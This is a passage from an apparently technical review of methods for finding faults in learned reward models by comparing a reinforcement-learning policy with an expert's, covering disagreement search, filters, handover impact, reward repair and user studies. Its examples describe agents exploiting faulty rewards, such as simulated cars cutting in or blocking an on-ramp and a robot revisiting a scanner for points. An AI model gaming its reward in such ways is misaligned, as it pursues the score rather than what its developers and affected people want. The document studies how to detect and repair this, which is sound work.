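5. After a set number of runs, the program pairs each of the Disagreer's branches with the stretch that the Leader drove from the same state. It scores the pairs and turns the highest-scoring ones into clips that show both agents on the screen at once.

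Amitai and Amir then swap the roles and repeat the procedure, because the Leader determines which states come up. Gajcin and colleagues used the same method to collect the data on their two drivers.

On a simulated highway, Amitai and Amir used ten runs, branches of ten steps, and a summary of five clips with 20 states each. For the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, they halved the lengths of the branches and clips. The search takes fairly little computation. A run of 100 steps with 30 disagreements takes 100 steps for the Leader and another 300 for the ten-step branches.

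The branches are there because many disagreements come to nothing. Two drivers may overtake a slow car on different sides and end up in the same place a few seconds later, even if each rated the other's choice as poor. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by where the two branches end. Since the agents' Q-values can be on different scales, the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

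$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

An agent's value for a state is its highest $Q'$ there. The program adds the Leader's and the Disagreer's values, $V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s)$, and calculates the importance of the disagreement as

$$\left|V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})\right|$$

where $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the two agents reach after $h$ steps.

To avoid near-copies, the program rejects a clip that begins or ends in the same state as one already in the summary, or that shares too many states with it (more than five on the highway, three in Frogger). It also rejects a clip if the two agents were in the same state just before the end, because their branches had converged by then.

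### Why the score hides conflicts of aim

This score is highest when one agent reaches a state that both agents rate highly and the other reaches a state that both rate poorly. That works well for comparing skill, since two agents with the same aim should mostly agree on which result is better. But an agent with a faulty reward model has a different aim from the expert, so their ratings can cancel out in the sum.

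Suppose the expert merges behind and the learned agent merges in front. The expert rates its own end state 0.9 and the learned agent's 0.2. The learned agent rates the expert's end state 0.2 and its own 0.9. Both end states total 1.1, so the importance is zero. The table compares this with two other disagreements.

| Disagreement | Expert's ratings (own end state, agent's) | Learned agent's ratings (expert's end state, own) | Importance, summed values | Importance, expert's values only |
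|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges behind or in front | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Takes the exit or misses it | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Overtakes on the left or right | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The summed score ranks the missed exit first, although the learned agent rates missing the exit as the worse outcome. The merge, where the two agents have opposite preferences, ties for last with a harmless choice of side.

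In general, the importance is $|a - b|$, where $a$ is how much the expert prefers its own end state to the learned agent's, and $b$ is how much the learned agent prefers its own to the expert's. When both agents prefer their own results, the score measures how unequal the two preferences are, so it is zero when they are equally strong. Amitai and Amir's user tests fit this pattern, since the clips helped people more with differences in skill than with differences in aim, though the tests also used different games for the two.

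The rescaling adds its own distortion. Suppose the expert's Q-values run from −1000, for a crash, to 20, while the learned agent's run from −10 to 20. After rescaling, a 5-point gap becomes 0.005 for the expert, but a 3-point gap becomes 0.1 for the learned agent. The sum then mostly reflects the learned agent's Q-values, which the developer has reason to doubt.

### Ranking by the expert's values alone

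The developer can fix this simply by leaving the learned agent's values out of the score. The merge then has an importance of 0.7 and goes to the top of the list. Rescaling no longer matters, because it doesn't change the order of differences on a single agent's scale. The developer can also keep the sign of the difference. A positive number means that, by the expert's estimate, the learned agent ended up somewhere worse, and a negative one means it may have found an improvement.

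Scoring with one set of values has a precedent in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023). The method runs a single agent, tries its second-best action in every state, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the two end states using the agent's own value function. The paper uses this to explain one agent's priorities, so it is not evidence that expert values identify reward faults.

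The expert's values must come from a source other than the suspect reward model, or they will contain the same fault. They must also be accurate in states that the learned agent creates, which the expert may never have encountered. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, found that an agent trained on the Atari game Amidar consistently overestimated future reward when placed in situations it wouldn't reach by its own play, while its estimates in ordinary play were much more accurate. An expert with this weakness would rate the state after a dangerous merge too highly, and the disagreement would rank too low on the list.

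The value of the last state covers only what happens afterwards, so the importance can also miss harm done during the branch. If the learned driver cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard, the harm may be over by the time the branch ends. Suppose the expert then rates both end states at 20 on its original scale. The importance is zero, although the true reward was −1 for merging in front and 4 for merging behind. The rule against reunited branches can make this worse, because a car that passes a cyclist too closely may soon be exactly where a car that left more room would be, and the program then discards the clip.

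Adding the rewards along each branch fixes this:

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^{E}_i + V^E(s^{E}_{+h})\right) - \left(\sum_{i=1}^{h} r^{\pi}_i + V^E(s^{\pi}_{+h})\right)$$

Here $r^E_i$ and $r^\pi_i$ are the rewards on the expert's and the learned agent's branches, on the scale used to train the expert. For the merge, the difference is (4 + 20) − (−1 + 20) = 5. With one-step branches, ranking states by this difference is close to ranking them by the expert's advantage, as in the performance difference lemma. Longer branches help when each action makes only a small change. One small turn of the wheel hardly matters if the expert takes over right after it, but ten in a row can put the car in front of another car.

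### Describing whole regions of disagreement

DISAGREEMENTS produces clips and leaves it to the viewer to work out what they have in common. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, produce a written description of where a new policy departs from the current one and what difference this makes. They look for diverging states, which have to meet two conditions:

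- The policies' most probable actions differ, or the actions match but their probabilities differ by more than a set amount.
- The most probable next states differ, or their probabilities differ by more than a second set amount.

The second condition removes disagreements that have no consequences, such as whether to press the accelerator when the car is already at top speed. But it can also remove real faults. If the state description doesn't include noise, for example, the program ignores the difference between a car that sounds its horn at every cyclist and one that stays quiet, because both reach the same next state.

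To search a large environment, the program starts a run and splits it in two at each diverging state, with each policy controlling one branch. It then looks for further divergences in both branches, whereas DISAGREEMENTS doesn't query the Leader inside the Disagreer's branches. Searching both branches reaches more states but soon takes a lot of computation. If every run passes ten diverging states, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible paths. Yao and colleagues therefore limit the number of successive splits, and say that a low limit is often sufficient in practice to find enough diverging states.

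The program then labels every state it has visited. States where the policies agree get a 0, and the others get a number that identifies the pair of actions, such as north for the other policy and east for the current one. A classifier learns to predict these labels using only short, readable rules about the state. Each rule describes a region where the policies differ in the same way, so a developer can read a few rules instead of thousands of states.

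The user chooses which outcomes to track, including any that aren't part of the reward. With a simulator, the program can run both policies and compare their averages. If it has only logged data from the current policy, it learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and simulates the new policy in that model. Repeating this on resampled data gives a confidence interval for the new policy's average. The program describes the new policy as better on an outcome if the current policy's result is below the interval, and worse if it is above. If the result is inside the interval, the program describes the difference as unknown.

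A careful driver's logs contain hardly any evidence of how cutting in affects traffic. Yao and colleagues assume there is enough data to learn an accurate model, which is reasonable for their small test domains but would be hard to justify for driving on real roads.

The first domain has 11 states with two actions in each, and the user cares about the length of the route and the number of visits to two desirable states. The program correctly found the two states where the policies diverge, and left out one where the actions differ but lead to the same place. It reported that from six of the starting points the new policy takes longer routes but visits the desirable states more often, and that the policies act alike from the other five.

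The second domain is a map that the agent crosses from the bottom left corner to the right edge, moving north, south or east. It earns 10 points at the goal and between 3 and 7 points in certain patches on the way. The user also wants it to stay in a horizontal band where $y$ is between 0.2 and 0.3, but the reward function gives no points for this. The program compared the current policy with the one that earns the most reward, and listed three changes of direction, each with the coordinates of its region. According to its output, these changes increase the reward but reduce the time spent in the band.

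A developer looking for a reward fault needs this kind of report, which shows the reward rising while something people want declines. But Yao and colleagues wrote the current policy by hand, chose which outcome the program tracked, and didn't test the descriptions on users. If a developer hadn't thought to track hard braking, the program would describe where the learned car merges differently but wouldn't mention the effect on the driver behind.

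Yao and colleagues also use their method to train policies that make only a few changes to the current one. On the map, a policy limited to two changes earned less than the best one but stayed longer in the band. If the current policy is trusted, a limit like this could keep the list of differences short enough to check in full.

### Handing over at one state

Neither a clip nor a rule measures how much a particular state contributes to the overall result. Lee's thesis proposes a measure based on a handover. Policy $\pi_0$ is in charge until it first reaches a state $s^*$. It then either stays in charge or hands over to $\pi_1$ for the rest of the run. The rewards before $s^*$ are the same in both cases and cancel out, so the impact of the state is the difference between the rewards after it:

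$$I(s^*) = V^{\text{after}}_{\pi_0 \to \pi_0} - V^{\text{after}}_{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$$

Lee calculates both terms from the environment's transition probabilities, without running a simulation. The program computes how often the agent will be in each state before and after the handover, giving later visits less weight. It then multiplies these frequencies by the reward in each state and sums the results.

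One test uses a standard four-by-three grid, with a goal worth +1, a lava square worth −1 and a penalty of 0.04 per step. The agent slips sideways on 20 per cent of its moves. Lee compares the best policy with one that takes the shortest path to the goal. The largest gap in Q-values, 0.066, is on the square next to the lava, but the agent seldom gets that far down the risky route. The square with the largest impact is next to the start. A single wrong step there lowers the expected return by only 0.038, but following the shortest path from there onwards lowers it by 0.191. The agent only occasionally slips onto that square, so the impact is 0.029.

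In blackjack, Lee compares the best way to play with the dealer's rule, which is to keep drawing cards until the total is at least 17. The state with the highest impact is a player's total of 16 against a dealer's 5. Stopping there wins 42 per cent of hands, while following the dealer's rule wins 25 per cent and takes the player over 21 in 62 per cent.

A developer could use the learned policy as $\pi_0$ and the expert as $\pi_1$ to see where a handover would help most. However, a state can have a high impact just because it comes early. In the earlier two-state example, where the learned policy earned 3.5 points less than the expert, a handover at state 1 recovers all 3.5 points because the expert then also makes the decision in state 2. A handover at state 2 recovers 0.5 points. The impacts add up to 4 points, more than the whole gap, so they can't be each state's share of it. Lee's method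 also requires a finite number of states and repeats the calculation for each one.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks states by experiment, using a technique borrowed from programmers, who use it to find the cause of a program's behaviour. In selected states, the agent takes a default action instead of its own. The default can be to continue in the same direction, or it can come from a second policy. If the default does just as well in a state, the original decision there didn't matter much. With the expert as the default, a developer who can tell a good run from a bad one could find which decisions affect whether a run is good or bad, even without Q-values.

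### Finding the differences from video

Recordings of human experts often don't include the actions taken. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only the video frames. To compare two policies, the method trains one neural network to recognise which policy produced a video, and a second to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. The second network is trained to keep as few frames as possible while ensuring that the first can recognise the policy from the frames it keeps but not from the rest.

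The experiment used a simulated building with six rooms, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. Both policies succeed, but one always enters the wrong room after picking up the key. Their episodes average about 32 and 39 steps. After training on roughly 1,000 videos of each policy, the second network gave its highest weights to the frames inside the wrong room.

This result is promising, but it is only one illustrated example with an obvious difference. The network also marks the frames that reveal which policy is acting, and these may come well after the decision that led to them, as in this example, where the agent made its mistake before it entered the room. If the expert's recordings were all from sunny days and the learned agent's from rainy ones, the network could also separate them by the weather. The other methods avoid this problem by putting both policies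 in the same state.

### What each method needs

Most of these methods assume that an agent chooses from a short list of actions. A steering angle can take any value, and two drivers will almost never choose exactly the same one, so a test for different actions would flag nearly every state. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how far apart the two policies' probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, it is

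$$\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average actions. With a spread of 1 degree, steering angles of 2 and 2.1 degrees give 0.005, and angles of 2 and 5 degrees give 4.5. Hussing and colleagues found that 1 is an important threshold for whether policies stay similar over many steps. But the measure depends on how consistent the policies are as well as on what they do. With a spread of 0.1 degrees, the harmless difference between 2 and 2.1 degrees rises from 0.005 to 0.5. A developer still has to rank the flagged states by their consequences.

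| Method | Simulator | Values or rewards | Actions | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISAGREEMENTS | yes, with resets | both agents' Q-values | discrete | the Leader's runs, then the other agent's |
| Yao and colleagues | yes, with resets, or logged data | outcomes that the user chooses | discrete | runs that switch between policies, or the logged states |
| Lee | no, but all transition probabilities | the reward in every state | discrete | every state, weighted by how often $\pi_0$ reaches it |
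| Liu and colleagues | no | none for comparing policies | not needed | the videos of each policy |

When the expert is a reinforcement learning agent and a good simulator is available, running DISAGREEMENTS with the expert's Q-values is a sensible place to start. Yao and colleagues' method could still work with a smaller trusted model that has no Q-values, provided that the developer can list the outcomes that matter.

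### Whose states to sample

Hussing and colleagues argue for comparing policies in the states that those policies visit. Two walking robots with different gaits pass through different positions, and those positions are part of how they behave. A fixed set of test states could give a lot of weight to positions that neither robot reaches. The researchers want to measure how much repeated training runs of one method differ, so they pool the states from all the runs. For debugging a reward model, it is better to keep the learned policy's states separate from the expert's, because the two sets reveal different faults.

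The learned agent's runs include states that it visits only because the reward model gives too much reward for something, such as the scanner that the warehouse robot goes back to. When the main run follows the expert, the program records the second scan only if the robot's branch from the junction is long enough to include it.

The expert's runs include situations that the learned agent avoids. Suppose the expert takes parcels through a loading bay and waits whenever a worker is in the way. The robot's reward model has no penalty for driving at people, but the robot has learned a quicker route that bypasses the bay. In the robot's runs, the two policies disagree only about which route to take, and both routes look harmless. Querying the robot at states from the expert's runs shows that it would keep going with a worker right in front of it. Nobody would notice this in normal use until something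 blocked the robot's usual route.

Each list is also less reliable for a different reason. The expert may act poorly in states that only the learned agent visits, so its action there may not be a good standard. States that only the expert visits have a different problem, because the learned agent may have had too little practice there to choose well, regardless of its reward model.

Some dangerous states may be missing from both lists. Delta, a program by He, Shi and colleagues in *Learning from the Test* (2026), searches more widely by making a small change to a starting state and running the agent and a challenger from there. It keeps the altered state for further changes if the run was unusual or seems likely to lead to a weakness. Across five simulated control tasks, Delta found an average of 2,518 cases per task in which the challenger earned more reward than the agent.

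Delta measures performance with the training reward, so it can't expose a fault in that reward. On the motorway, the reward model gives the learned driver 7 points and the expert 4, so Delta would find no problem with the learned driver. A developer could keep the search but reverse the test, with the expert as the challenger, and collect the starting states where the learned agent beats the expert by the widest margin under the reward model.

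## Telling a faulty reward from weak training or a harmless tie

Two policies trained on the same reward will disagree in many states, so a disagreement with an expert doesn't by itself mean the reward model is faulty.

### Why policies with the same reward disagree

An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value can switch actions after a tiny change in its estimates. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens while agents learn to play Atari games. A single training update changed the highest-valued action in roughly 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000.

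Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5 per cent of the agent's decisions. If a developer compared two copies saved one update apart over 1,000 decisions, the copies would disagree on about 50, even though they have the same reward and play about equally well.

Near-ties seem to explain part of this. If an agent's estimates for two actions are 4.02 and 4.01, a very small error reverses their order. Schaul and colleagues found less switching with a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the others. However, most switches were between actions that do different things, so a developer can't remove them by listing equivalent actions.

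Separate training runs can also produce different behaviors. When Hussing and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run, one policy began with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots learning to put a peg into a hole. Some training runs produced a policy that drops the peg above the hole and grasps it again at a better angle. This maneuver works in simulation but often fails on a real robot because it needs precise timing.

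Differences between training runs with the same reward can be larger than the effect of changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured the same behavioural effect after every run. The effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with one reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the other. Someone who compared only the second runs would conclude that switching to the other reward raises the effect by 0.18, while someone who compared only the third runs would conclude that it lowers the effect by 0.047.

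### A filter for conflicting preferences

Gajcin and colleagues designed a filter to separate ability-based disagreements, where one policy is less skilled, from preference-based ones, where both policies are competent but pursue different aims. A faulty reward model gives an agent the wrong aim, so a developer would hope to find its effects among the preference-based disagreements.

The program collects disagreements as DISAGREEMENTS does and keeps one only if all three of these conditions hold:

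- **Both agents are confident.** The program converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, with each action's share proportional to $e^{Q}$. It takes the largest share for each agent, and the average of the two must be above $\alpha = 0.8$.
- **They value the disagreement state alike.** An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, as in DISAGREEMENTS. The two agents' values must differ by less than $\beta = 0.1$.
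- **They value their own outcomes alike.** Each agent's value for the state where its own branch ends must be within $\gamma = 0.1$ of the other's.

Two competent drivers starting from the same position should expect to do about equally well, and by their own standards they should then do so, even if they take different routes. If one of them ends up in a position that it rates much lower, it probably drove badly.

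At the motorway merge, the learned agent's Q-values are 7 for merging in front and 4 for merging behind, so its largest share is $e^7/(e^7+e^4) = 0.95$. The expert's Q-values for the same actions are −1 and 4, so its largest share is 0.99. The average of the two shares is 0.97. The table adds illustrative figures for the other two disagreements from the discussion of DISAGREEMENTS.

| Disagreement | Average confidence | Gap in value of starting state | Gap in value of own outcomes | Kept? |
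|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges behind or in front | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | yes |
| Takes the exit or misses it | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | no, outcomes differ |
| Overtakes on the left or right | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | no, low confidence |

The filter is clearly better than the DISAGREEMENTS score at finding conflicting goals, because it keeps the merge, which the score ranked last, and drops the missed exit, which the score ranked first.

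A weakness of the confidence condition is that it depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 10 would leave both policies the same, but it would lower the average confidence at the merge from 0.97 to 0.60, so the filter would drop the merge.

The other two conditions can exclude disagreements caused by the worst reward faults. Suppose a reward model gives an exploit such a high reward that the learned agent rates its outcome at 0.95, while the expert rates its ordinary outcome at 0.7. Because the gap is 0.25, the filter classifies the disagreement as a difference in ability. For debugging, it is safer to use the filter to decide which disagreements to examine first than to discard everything it rejects.

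### Turning the remaining disagreements into an explanation

Gajcin and colleagues then look for what the remaining disagreements have in common. For each feature of the state, such as the car's speed, the program takes its value at the end of both branches and subtracts one from the other. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference $\bar d$ is too large to be chance:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

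where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of disagreements. If the p-value is below 0.05, the program adds the feature to a sentence made from a template. In their example, the safety-minded policy prefers states with a lower speed, a smaller heading, smaller values of both position coordinates and a larger steering angle.

A developer could work out from this that one car hangs back and the other pushes ahead, but the sentence doesn't mention the other car. A feature can also pass the test without mattering much. With 927 disagreements and a standard deviation of 3 units of speed, an average difference of 0.2 units would be significant, even though the cars start at a speed of 15.

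### The lane-merging experiment

In the simulated merge, the other car drives straight ahead at constant speed. At each step the agent can speed up or slow down by 10 per cent, turn the wheel 3 degrees either way, or change nothing. It earns 1,000 points for merging, and loses 1,000 for crashing and 10 for leaving the road. The reward also includes a weighted sum of five features, one of which is progress along the road.

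Gajcin and colleagues trained a safety-focused policy with a weight of 0 on progress. For each weight from 1 to 4, they trained two policies for 100,000 steps and a third for 10,000 steps, too few to learn the task. For each comparison, they collected disagreements from 1,000 episodes, with branches of up to ten steps.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safety-minded policy | Of these, preference-based | Disagreements between two policies with the same reward | Disagreements with the under-trained policy |
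|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 2,691 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 (7%) | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 (9%) | 1,843 | 2,006 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 (34%) | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The filter classed none of the disagreements in the last two columns as preference-based. Gajcin and colleagues also checked how the cars drove. With a weight of 1, the car merged behind, just as the safety-minded car did, so zero was the correct count. With higher weights, it sped up and merged in front.

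This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The under-trained policy had learned nothing useful, whereas a policy that needs debugging may be fairly competent but both slightly under-trained and wrongly rewarded. The experiment covers one simulated task, and the researchers set the thresholds by hand. They didn't ask users whether the explanations helped, and they didn't find or repair a faulty reward model.

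The counts total exactly 2,000 and 3,000 over 1,000 episodes, which suggests that nearly the same two or three disagreements came up in every episode. If so, the 927 preference-based disagreements may represent only a few distinct situations, and the t-test, which treats them as independent, will make the differences look more certain than they are.

### A control pair with the same reward

The most useful result for debugging is the number of disagreements between policies with the same reward. With a weight of 1 on progress, two such policies disagreed 2,910 times, while one of them disagreed with the safety-minded policy 1,490 times. A developer who saw only the second number might well have blamed the reward.

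The remedy is to train at least one more policy on the suspect reward model, changing only the random seed, and compare it with the learned policy in the same way. It is better to check each kind of situation separately. The two comparisons may involve different states, so subtracting one count from the other won't work. If five policies trained on the same reward model all cut in at the merge and the expert never does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of them overtake on the left and two on the right, the reward model probably doesn't favour either side.

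Behaviour that differs between training runs can still come from a reward fault. Only some runs produced the peg-dropping policies, for example. An exploit is worth fixing even if it appears in just one run out of five.

Hussing and colleagues' training method could reduce the noise in these comparisons. Each run keeps two estimates of every Q-value, and the method makes the agent choose more randomly wherever they differ. On 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, it reduced the measured difference between runs about a hundredfold with little loss of reward. But to use it, a developer would have to retrain the suspect policy, and the new policy might not show the behaviour that caused concern.

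Control runs also can't distinguish a bad reward from weak training shared by every run. If every run stops too early, or every car lacks a sensor for the driver behind, all five policies may make the same mistake. To tell these causes apart, the developer has to check the score the reward model gives each branch.

### Four possible causes of a disagreement

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) describes a simple test of this kind for a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands worse than a human pilot. The developer scores both landings with the reward function. If the human's landing scores higher, the reward function ranks them correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better landing. If the human's landing scores the same or lower, the reward function is wrong.

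Ng recommends repeating a test like this over many errors and counting the results. If 95 per cent of the errors come from the scoring function, better training can fix only about 5 per cent. In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator first. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the problem is in the simulator.

Ng's test assumes that the human did better. A developer with thousands of disagreements can't assume that about each one, so someone also has to judge which branch, if either, was better. Adding that judgement to the test gives four main outcomes. This extension is inferred from Ng's test and hasn't been tested experimentally.

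| A person's judgement | Reward model's scores | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's branch is better | learned policy's branch is equal or higher | the reward model is wrong | correct it and retrain |
| Expert's branch is better | expert's branch is higher | the policy failed to follow its reward | train longer, or check what the agent can observe |
| Neither is better | about equal | the choice is a tie | move on |
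| Learned policy's branch is better | learned policy's branch is higher | the expert is wrong | keep the reward and note the expert's mistake |

If the person prefers the learned policy's branch but the reward model scores the expert's higher, both the expert and the reward model are wrong, and the agent did well by accident. If the person sees no difference but the scores are far apart, the reward model is rewarding something that people don't care about. That may be harmless in this state but cause trouble in another.

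The procedure can easily give a wrong answer if the branches are too short. If the warehouse robot's branch ends as soon as it turns back to the scanner, the reward model scores it 1 point below the expert's, and the developer wrongly blames the training. If the branch runs until the robot delivers the parcel, it includes the second scan, and the developer can see that the fault is in the reward.

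The person judging the branches also needs to see more than the people who supplied the training data did. Those people saw only the forward camera view, and someone who judges from that view alone will probably also prefer the quicker merge and conclude that the expert is wrong.

### One merge, worked through

Suppose a developer runs both policies 20 times from the start of the merge, because the traffic varies a little. The reward model gives the learned policy an average of 6.9 and the expert 4.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference is 2.8, and its standard error is

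$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{20} + \frac{0.5^2}{20}} = 0.16$$

so the reward model clearly favours the learned policy's branch. The policy has followed its reward, and the scores are too far apart for a tie.

The developer then shows a driving instructor the 20 pairs of drives, including the view behind the car, without revealing which policy produced each drive. The instructor prefers the expert's drive in 19 pairs and says the other car forces the driver behind to brake hard. The cause is therefore probably a fault in the reward model.

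The developer corrects the reward model by subtracting 8 points for hard braking. The learned policy's drives now average −1.1, and the expert's still average 4.1. The new reward correctly ranks the expert's drives higher on average, but an agent trained on it may still not learn to merge behind.

### Correcting the reward and retraining

To confirm the diagnosis, the developer should train several policies on the corrected reward and several on the old one, then check whether the disagreement disappears with the corrected reward. A single new run is weak evidence because retraining can change an action even if the reward stays the same. With five policies per reward, five of the ten might cut in and the other five merge behind. If the correction had no effect, the chance that the five cutting in were exactly the five trained on the old reward would be 1 in 252.

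A bad correction can also remove the disagreement. Suppose the developer decides that the car is rushing and changes the reward model to add 1 point per second instead of subtracting it. Merging in front now scores 13 and merging behind scores 16, so the car stops cutting in. But hanging back for ten seconds scores 20, so the car will do that instead. Many reward errors can produce the same disagreement, so the developer has to search for new disagreements after every correction.

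Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate much of this process for hand-written rewards. Their program trains a policy on the reward and pairs its runs with runs from a reference policy. It collects judgements of which run in each pair is better, learns a correction to add to the reward, retrains, and repeats the cycle.

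Many corrections would fit the same judgements, so the program favours small and specific ones. Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, it keeps the correction close to zero. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse run's score and leaving the better run's score unchanged. For the merging car, that would mean subtracting points for cutting in instead of adding points for merging behind.

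They tested this on four simulated tasks with known reward faults. In one, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join. In another, the reward for managing a pandemic left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. After the repairs, the learned policies did better than the reference policies on all four tasks.

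One alternative they tested compared the learned policy's runs only with each other. Even with the same method of fitting the correction, it needed more judgements than the full program on three of the four tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that comparing a learned policy with a reference policy helps repair a reward.

The program still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the results aren't evidence that the reference has to be an expert. The judgements provided the knowledge of what is good, and the reference only had to behave differently enough to make them informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated those judgements from the true reward, with some noise, so the results don't show how well people would do. On one task, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, training for much longer on the repaired reward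 made the policy worse. A disagreement that disappears after a correction may therefore come back with more training.

### Showing what the reward model pays for

A developer can also examine a reward model without a reference policy, by comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) generates such comparisons automatically. Each explanation shows a short stretch of the agent's behaviour, an alternative from the same starting state, and the average reward the model gives each. For the merge, an explanation could show the car cutting in and the car dropping back, with a higher average reward for cutting in.

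A program could generate countless alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues choose among them with a weighted sum of six criteria:

- **Validity:** the two stretches receive very different rewards.
- **Proximity:** they are otherwise similar, in the agent's positions and actions and in the objects around it.
- **Diversity:** the explanation differs from earlier ones in its length, its starting time and whether the alternative scores higher or lower.
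- **State importance:** the policy strongly favours some actions over others in the starting state.
- **Realisticness:** the alternative scores well, and so is something an agent trained on this reward might do.
- **Sparsity:** both stretches are short.

The paper compares two ways of finding good alternatives. The simpler one departs from the original behaviour for three actions and then lets the policy continue. The other builds a tree of possible action sequences, tries random continuations and explores the promising branches more. The tree search took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 5 for the simpler method.

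The test used a small grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. Wehner and colleagues first learned a reward model from 1,000 expert demonstrations. They then trained a neural network, as a stand-in for a human reader, on 800 explanations and checked how well it predicted the reward model's scores for new stretches of behaviour. The tree search gave the best results, and random alternatives gave the worst. Validity mattered most, while sparsity made almost no difference.

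The best correlation between the predictions and the actual scores was only about 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 per cent of the variation. Some of the reward model's behaviour therefore remained unexplained after hundreds of examples, far more than a person would read. Short explanations unsurprisingly didn't help the network, since it can take in dozens of features at once, but they might help a person a great deal. The study had no human participants and covered one reward model in one environment.

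Both an expert's branch and a generated alternative show what the reward model rewards, but the expert's branch helps more with debugging because it also suggests what the model should reward. With a generated alternative, the reader has to know whether it is better than the policy's branch.

### Searching for errors without an expert

Both policies may also stay away from the states where the reward model is most wrong. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for such states directly. Their program invents behaviour that the reward model scores very highly and asks a person whether it is really good. It looks for the course of events $\tau$ that maximises

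$$\sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat R(s,a,s') + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward model and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of those events according to a learned model of the environment. A high $\lambda$ keeps the invented behaviour realistic, while a low one lets the program look for more extreme errors. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the reward model on the labels. It also invents behaviour that scores very low, that makes several copies of the reward model disagree, or that is unlike anything already labelled.

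In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap in the upper right. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to the goal. The reward model wrongly learned that going further in that direction was also good, so the first high-scoring examples the program invented were in the upper right corner. A simulated user labelled them neutral, and later examples moved to the goal. The final agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time.

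The example shows how a search for high scores can reveal an error before anyone runs the agent, but it doesn't show that this kind of search caused the good result. Performance on the map didn't suffer when Reddy and colleagues left out the high-scoring inventions and kept the other three kinds, but it fell when they left out the ones that made copies of the reward model disagree.

The researchers also simulated the users. Their method depends on a good model of the environment. In a car-racing game, the program produced scenes that nobody could interpret until the researchers restricted it to realistic driving. On the motorway, the environment model would have to predict how the driver behind reacts. Otherwise, the merges the program generates would look harmless.

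Searching for high scores is also a poor way to find good behaviour that the reward model scores too low. Suppose the model penalises a car for the time it loses by pulling over for an ambulance. The search will never turn up examples of pulling over, so nobody will get the chance to say that it was right. An expert driver would pull over, so comparing the learned policy with the expert would show both the disagreement and the low score.

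## User studies: do people judge better when shown differences?

A program can find and rank disagreements, but a person must still judge which of the two branches is better. The diagnosis of the merge relied on a driving instructor's judgement, and real viewers may do much worse. Three papers report tests of whether people understand or judge policies better when they see how two of them differ. In two, seeing the differences helped with at least some tasks, but in the third it often made the task slower or harder.

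### Why a contrast might help

Someone who asks why a driver merged in front usually wants to know why the driver didn't merge behind. Researchers call the alternative the foil, and an explanation that addresses it contrastive. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) summarises Miller's 2019 review, which connected research on how people explain things to each other with work on explaining AI. According to that summary, contrastive explanations are often shorter and easier to produce than complete ones, but they make sense only if the event and the foil are similar in important ways. The faulty car and the expert both stay on the road, stop at red lights and complete the merge, so an explanation of how they differ can leave out those behaviours.

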